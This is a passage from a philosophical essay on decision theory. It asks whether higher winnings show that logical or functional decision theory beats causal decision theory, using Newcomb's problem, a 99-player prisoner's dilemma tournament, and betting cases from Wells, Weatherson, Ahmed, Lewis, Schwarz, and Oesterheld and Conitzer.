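A CDT agent buys a box anyway. It treats the contents as fixed and considers what the seller might have predicted. If p₀ is its probability that she predicted no purchase, and p₁ and p₂ are its probabilities that she predicted each box, then the first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to at least 1, so the agent gives at least one box a 50 percent or better chance of containing money. It expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying that box, even though it knows that after paying, it will think the box is probably empty. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, decision theories that recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem recommend buying nothing here.

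One can extend the idea to the tournament by asking how many points an agent could be sure of getting. Any player can guarantee itself 1 point per game by defecting, or 98 points in the open place. The CDT agent ends with 294 and the LDT agent with 196, so neither falls below what it could have guaranteed. Both theories therefore pass this test in the tournament, but CDT fails it when the seller offers her boxes.

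This standard is useful because both sides can agree on the guaranteed amount, which doesn't depend on whose moves would change with the agent's. The standard doesn't always favour LDT, though. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent that has lost the coin toss hands over money it could have kept. The agent can reply that paying was part of a policy with a positive expected value before the toss, but then the two sides have to agree on when to measure the loss.

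### Whether fairness can be neutral

One could call a problem fair if all the agents that actually make the same move get the same average payoff. This definition doesn't assume either theory. It counts the open place among 98 LDT agents as fair, and also Newcomb's problem if the predictor is equally accurate about everyone. LDT loses the first test and CDT loses the second, so neither theory dominates. The definition's weakness is that it also counts the $20 bill problem as fair. The LDT agent never picks up the money, so Omega never carries out its threat, and agents that make the same move still get the same payoff.

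Under a stricter definition, a fair problem could not name any decision theory. It could mention "the agent in this place" or "a copy of that agent", but not "98 LDT agents". Newcomb's problem and the comparison of whole pools would pass, while the $20 bill and the substitution test would fail. Although this rule mentions neither theory, it favours LDT in practice because it excludes every tournament against a particular population, and anyone who enters a real tournament will face one.

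A more even-handed approach is to allow both theories to be named, but to give them matching roles. The agent in the open place could play 98 LDT agents in one tournament, 98 CDT agents in another, and 98 agents of its own kind in a third:

| The 98 opponents | LDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| All LDT agents | 196 | 294 |
| All CDT agents | 98 | 98 |
| All of the same kind as the agent | 196 | 98 |
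| **Total** | **490** | **490** |

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the two agents tie exactly. Per opponent, the LDT agent's three results add up to 2R + P and the CDT agent's to T + 2P, so the LDT agent wins when

$$2R > T + P$$

as long as R is large enough for LDT agents to cooperate with each other. Hofstadter's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 also give a tie. With Dai's payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, the LDT agent wins by 1,078 points to 784.

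These totals weight the three tournaments equally, which is arbitrary. The right weights depend on which opponents an agent is likely to meet, and people who agree on a definition of fairness can still disagree about that. An agent that expects to play mostly against its own kind should give more weight to the last tournament, where LDT does better, while one that expects to be an outsider among LDT agents should give more weight to the first, where CDT does better.

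## Whether higher scores show that a decision theory is better

People who agree on which agents to compare may still disagree about what the comparison proves. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, yet many philosophers think that two-boxing is rational. In the tournament, a CDT agent that takes the open place among 98 LDT agents scores 294, while an LDT agent in the same place scores 196. Whether either result counts against the lower-scoring agent's theory depends on how winnings bear on rationality.

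### The argument from winnings

One-boxers have a taunt for two-boxers: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version of the argument that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price published in 2012:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
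4. Therefore CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps of their argument, which follow from the description of the problem. The disputed step is the one from "foreseeably does better on average" to "is rational".

One could fill the gap with the principle that rational agents maximise their expected return. Wells objects in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) that this begs the question. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, the expected return is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. But these figures are calculated by treating the agent's choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box, and causal theorists deny that such evidence should guide the choice. Wells thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best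 explanation. One-boxers are richer on average, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they choose rationally and two-boxers don't.

### Why causal theorists aren't impressed

Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered in 1978 that a good predictor who richly rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), arguing that two-boxers are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational" and that, by the time they chose, there was no million for them to take or leave.

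Wells illustrates the reply with a problem he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer fills the opaque one if he judges that the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month and makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and makes $1,000. Blue's higher earnings don't show that he chooses better, since he leaves $1,000 behind every month. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with some neural property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. On his view, E explains the one-boxers' millions just as blue eyes explain Blue's.

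An LDT agent would take both boxes in Bluecomb too, because its eye colour doesn't depend on the output of its algorithm. So LDT's proponents already accept that some people get rich without choosing well. They need to distinguish these people from Newcomb's one-boxers, and they do so by whether the prediction depends on the agent's decision function.

The philosopher William MacAskill criticized this distinction in 2019. In his example, a physical condition inclines people to take one box and also leads to money being in that box. With no predictor involved, FDT recommends taking both boxes, as it recommends smoking in the lesion problem. If someone instead looks at the condition and fills the box accordingly, FDT presumably recommends taking one box, though the change seems trivial. A defender replied that adding this person makes a difference only if they run the agent's decision procedure,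 in which case the problem is Newcomb's problem. This reply preserves the distinction, but an LDT agent facing Wells's brain scan might then have to find out how the scan works before choosing.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, also argues against the causal reply. He calls this reply the "opportunity defence", because it rests on the claim that two-boxers never had an opportunity to make more. In a Frankfurt case, a person does something of their own accord, but a standby device would have made them do it if they hadn't. Philosophers who use these cases typically say that the person had no opportunity to act otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts that verdict can't use the opportunity defence.

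Lewis himself hoped that one-boxers could accept the causal moral without giving up their theory. Surely a predictor could enrich the irrational, whatever rationality turned out to be? He tried to imagine a predictor who leaves a million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by the evidential standard, and found that the story contradicts itself:

- If taking one box is the irrational choice, taking it is strong evidence of a million, and so it is rational by the evidential standard.
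- If taking both boxes is the irrational choice, the same reasoning makes it rational.
- If neither choice is irrational, the predictor never leaves a million, and taking one box just gives up $1,000, which is irrational after all.

An evidential agent can't foresee being rewarded for an irrational choice, because expecting the reward would make the choice rational by the agent's own standard. Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff.

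### The same argument in the tournament

A causal theorist can apply the argument from winnings to the open place among 98 LDT agents. The argument would be that CDT agents get more there than LDT agents, and everyone can see this, so LDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option. A causal theorist who rejects this form of argument in Newcomb's problem can't use it to show that CDT is correct, but can still use it against an opponent who accepts it there, since that opponent has to explain why it fails in the tournament.

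LDT's defenders can answer much as Wells does. LDT-Prime, Yudkowsky's uncorrelated logical agent, also scores 294, so the CDT agent's lack of correlation, the tournament's equivalent of having blue eyes, best explains its score.

The causal theorist's explanation in Newcomb's problem passes a similar check. The predictor occasionally misjudges a two-boxer, who then finds a full box and leaves with $1,001,000. In each problem, a follower of the lower-scoring theory who has the lucky property does at least as well as the winners. Such agents are rare, though, because a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time misjudges only one two-boxer in a hundred, and LDT-Prime exists only if a logical agent can differ enough from the rest.

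If explaining a low score by lucky properties protects LDT here, it is hard to see why it doesn't also protect CDT there. An LDT defender has to add that an agent controls its decision function's output, unlike its eye colour. I think that is a serious claim, but the scores don't support it.

Causal theorists have their own reason for treating the tournament as a good test and Newcomb's problem as a bad one. Wells argues that winnings reveal something about rationality only when the agents' circumstances don't differ systematically. But his definition of circumstances, taken from Lewis, covers only how outcomes depend causally on acts, so a logical theorist wouldn't accept it.

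Lewis's proof points to one difference between CDT's loss in Newcomb's problem and LDT's loss in the tournament. A CDT agent that learned it was about to take one box would expect about $990,000, so it knows that it would be rich if it made the choice it calls irrational. An LDT agent in the open place that learned it was about to defect would expect 98 points, because its opponents would be about to defect as well. Defecting earns more points in the tournament for a different kind of agent. LDT's defenders could say that only the CDT agent envies something it could have had by choosing differently. However, this argument compares the agents by what each would expect on learning its own choice, and in the smoking lesion problem LDT's own proponents say that good news isn't a reason to act.

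The tournament weakens the case for LDT more than it strengthens the case for CDT. Causal theorists defend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem by appealing to dominance, and they have always explained away the million dollars that two-boxers miss. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for functional decision theory, a form of LDT, largely on the grounds that its followers get more of what they want, so a lower score counts against that argument.

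### Giving everyone the same chance

Wells looked for a problem in which causal agents do better and unequal opportunities can't explain why. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, for no added benefit.

A predictor, which we can suppose is perfect, then forecasts whether the agent will buy and sets a light. It turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and it expects the agent to take the box for free, and off if the box holds the invoice and it expects the agent to buy. In the other two cases it decides by tossing a coin. The agent can look at the light at no cost before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

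Here is what an evidential agent expects from each choice, before counting the $2,000 fee:

| | Buys the box | Takes it for free |
|---|---|---|
| **After seeing the light on** | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
| **After seeing the light off** | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| **Without seeing the light** | −$2,000 | +$1,000 |

If the light is on and the agent buys the box, the predictor must have predicted a purchase. After that prediction, the light comes on only if the box holds the cheque, so the agent is sure to gain $3,000. If the agent takes the box for free with the light on, the chance of the cheque is only two in three. If the light is off, the box certainly holds the invoice if the agent takes it for free, and has a one in three chance of holding the cheque if the agent buys it.

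Whatever the light shows, the evidential agent will want to buy. Before looking, it wants to take the box for free, and it knows that looking will change its mind. So it pays $2,000 not to see the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent knows that buying never changes the contents, so it looks at the light, still takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. A fair coin determined the box's contents for both agents, so Wells concludes that the causal agent is richer because it chooses better.

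One reply is that an evidential agent would do just as well if it could bind itself in advance. Wells points out that the causal agent can't bind itself either and still does better. An updateless agent also avoids the loss, because it chooses a policy before seeing the light. The coin doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm, so a policy of taking the box for free in every case is worth $1,000. The case therefore counts against EDT but not against updateless versions of LDT.

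In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which Wells's claim holds. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each. He offers another case in which causal agents have the same opportunities to make money as evidential agents but end up worse off.

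As Weatherson summarises the objection, the two agents aren't in the same position even at the first stage, because one expects to reason evidentially later and the other causally. Weatherson replies that players in Newcomb's problem also have different expectations, since the one-boxer thinks the box on the table is full and the two-boxer thinks it is empty. If different expectations make a comparison unfair, the original argument for one-boxing fails too. This seems right to me. The difference doesn't arise in the tournament, because a CDT agent and an LDT agent who know the set-up both expect the other 98 to cooperate.

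### Winning because of an irrelevant number

Weatherson offers a case of his own, which doesn't depend on what agents expect to do later. A fair coin lands, and a player called Chooser sees it. Chooser then says "Up" or "Down", and a Demon who has predicted Chooser's strategy hears this and guesses how the coin landed. The payoffs to Chooser are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
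| **Heads, Up** | 40 | 400 |
| **Heads, Down** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tails, Up** | 40 | 28 |
| **Tails, Down** | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "Up". After tails, an agent that says "Down" reveals that the coin landed tails, so the Demon guesses correctly and the agent gets 44. An agent whose strategy is to say "Up" either way reveals nothing, so the Demon guesses at random and the agent gets an average of 34 after tails. An evidential agent prefers 44 to 34 and says "Down".

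Causal theories differ over what to do here, because the better act depends on what the Demon predicted. After tails, saying "Up" would earn 34 or 40 on average, depending on the prediction, and saying "Down" would earn 22 or 44. Dmitri Gallow's version of causal decision theory in effect compares the totals, 74 and 66, so the agent says "Up".

Over many plays, the evidential agent gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. The Demon cannot reliably predict Gallow's agent, who sometimes collects the 400 and averages 127.

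But neither agent considers the 400 when deciding what to do after tails, the only point where they disagree. If the 400 were some other positive number x, their choices would stay the same, and Gallow's agent would average (108 + x)/4, which is less than the evidential agent's average whenever x is below 60. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists can't consistently rely on the argument from winnings. In his view, winnings measure which theory would have been best to adopt at the start, while the theories he compares assess options from the moment of choice onward.

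Weatherson exempts theories like the one in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which don't look forward in this way. An updateless agent would compare the two strategies before the coin landed, reveal nothing when x is 400, and say "Down" after tails when x is 50. In Weatherson's game it always does at least as well as either rival. The tournament covers these exempted theories, because an updateless agent in the open place foreseeably scores less than a CDT agent even though it too compares whole policies. It can't choose a policy for itself alone, because whatever it chooses is also the policy of its 98 opponents.

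### Which successes to count

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a journal and published much of his report on his blog as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He doubts that agents who follow the theory do better in any sense that both sides would accept.

One of Schwarz's examples is blackmail. A man can prevent a ruinous disclosure by paying a blackmailer $1, once. If he is known to refuse, he may have been an unlikely target, but the blackmailer has approached him anyway. Among people who face this choice, those who pay do far better. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the times when nobody tried to blackmail them. Schwarz accepts that it can make sense to count these, but he would rather test a theory on a wide range of decision problems, ignoring how the agents came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally do best on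 that test, though he admits he can't prove it is the right one.

A defender in the comments replied that FDT agents do pay when the blackmailer is unreliable enough. How unreliable can be worked out. Suppose disclosure costs $100,000, and the blackmailer approaches people he expects to pay, with the same error rate e for payers and refusers. Always paying costs $1 × (1 − e) on average and always refusing costs $100,000 × e, so refusing is better only if

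$$e < \frac{1}{100{,}001}$$

That makes FDT's advice much less strange than it first appears. Schwarz correctly replied that, at some level of reliability, a man following FDT would still accept ruin rather than pay a dollar.

Schwarz's second example, Procreation, is closer to the tournament. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather exist miserably than not exist. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, so on his reading FDT recommends having them. You end up miserable, while a CDT agent stays childless and content. The FDT agent does worse because it considers what its theory recommends to everyone who follows it, not just the effects of its own disposition. An LDT agent in the open place gives up 98 points for the same reason.

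Defenders had two main replies. The first was that the father can't have faced the same choice unless his own existence depended on it too, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answered that you need only have reason to believe he faced the same choice. The second was that the comparison is unequal, because the CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while the FDT agent chooses between a bad life and none. The logical theorist makes the same complaint about the open place.

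The defender who discussed blackmail also proposed treating thought experiments like unit tests in software. A decision theory takes a description of the problem and outputs a strategy, which the test scores. The theory passes if no other strategy would have scored higher. He claimed that FDT passes every such test. Schwarz replied that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing. The tournament supports Schwarz's point, because FDT fails a test that puts the strategy only into the open place but passes one that puts it into all 99 LDT agents.

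### Losing by one's own lights

These disputes all involve comparing one agent with another. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid such a comparison by devising a bet in which a CDT agent pays $1 for one of two boxes and loses 25 cents on average.

A causal theorist might object that the phrase "a loss in expectation" assumes the evidential way of calculating expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier stage. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. On Monday the agent treats its own future purchase like any other predictable event. It expects to lose 25 cents on Tuesday, so it pays 20 cents to avoid the sale. The agent is then certain to lose 20 cents, which it could have kept by declining both offers.

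This is closer to a neutral test than any comparison of winnings, because on Monday the agent itself expects its Tuesday self to choose badly.

One response from causal theorists is that the agent could make itself unpredictable by tossing a coin to choose a box. But a seller who can see it tossing a coin could empty both boxes whenever it does. She also doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 60 percent of the time, she can put $2.20 in the box she expects the agent to leave. The agent then values one of the boxes at $1.10 or more, but the box it buys is worth 88 cents on average.

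Another response accepts the Monday payment. Schwarz's 2021 blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses a different sequence of bets, in which a CDT agent makes two choices that are jointly worse than an available alternative. He argues that an agent controls only its present act and should treat its future acts like somebody else's. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma also do worse than they could have, and he doesn't think that makes either of them irrational. By the same reasoning, it would be sensible for the agent to pay 20 cents on Monday to prevent its own purchase on Tuesday. The argument doesn't defend Tuesday's purchase, because that is a single choice.

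A better reply may be to change the theory slightly. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the agent could consider several probability distributions, including one in which the first box is probably empty and another in which the second box is probably empty. An agent that judges each option by its worst case buys nothing and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells go further in *Why Take Both Boxes?* by rejecting the dominance principle behind the usual case for two-boxing, though they offer another argument for two-boxing. The bet is therefore strong evidence against the orthodox form of CDT but much weaker evidence for one-boxing.

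It also doesn't help decide between the theories in the tournament, where both kinds of agent get the scores they expect and neither would pay to avoid playing.

### Acts, dispositions and designs

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) suggests that one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem have different experiments in mind. One experiment varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, and taking both boxes then always adds $1,000. The other varies the agent's decision theory and lets an accurate predictor respond to it, and the one-boxing theory then earns far more. Both experiments measure causal effects, so someone who thinks in causal terms can still recommend one-boxing.

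Greene favours the second experiment. He wants a theory whose success carries over to other problems, such as the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where evidential agents take both and tend to end up poor. The tournament makes it necessary to ask a further question, namely whether to vary the theory in one agent or wherever it runs. Assume again that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time:

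| What varies | Newcomb's problem | Open place among 98 LDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| **One act** | Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 | Defecting is better by 98 points |
| **One agent's decision theory** | LDT is better by $979,000 | CDT is better by 98 points |
| **An algorithm's output wherever it runs** | Taking one box is better by $979,000 | Cooperating is better by 98 points |

The second and third rows give the same result in Newcomb's problem, because the only other place where the agent's algorithm matters is the predictor's forecast about that agent. Someone impressed by the one-boxers' millions could be impressed for either row's reason. In the tournament the two rows give different results, and the case for LDT needs the third. The second row favours whichever theory makes the newcomer richest. By that measure, the best newcomer would take one box in Newcomb's problem and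 defect against the 98, as LDT-Prime does.

In arguing for constrained maximisation, Gauthier moved from the second row to a conclusion about acts. He evaluated one agent's disposition, which in the open place would favour defection, and held that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational. Derek Parfit thought this step was a mistake, and in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) he renewed an earlier attempt to refute Gauthier, who had conceded that the moral act may be worse for the agent and that the agent may know this. On Parfit's view, it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. A causal theorist who agrees can admit that the one-boxing disposition is better to have before the predictor looks, and still hold that taking both boxes is the rational act.

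Schwarz treats what an engineer should build as a further, separate question. He says that if he wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. In the tournament, defecting against a cooperator gains a player 1 point and lowers the other player's score by 2, so a CDT agent would cooperate if it valued each of its opponent's points more than half as much as one of its own. A field of 100 such agents would score 198 points each, the same as 100 LDT agents. But they would be no safer from defectors than the LDT agents. If a selfish CDT agent replaced one of them, it would score 297, and the other 99 would score 196 each.
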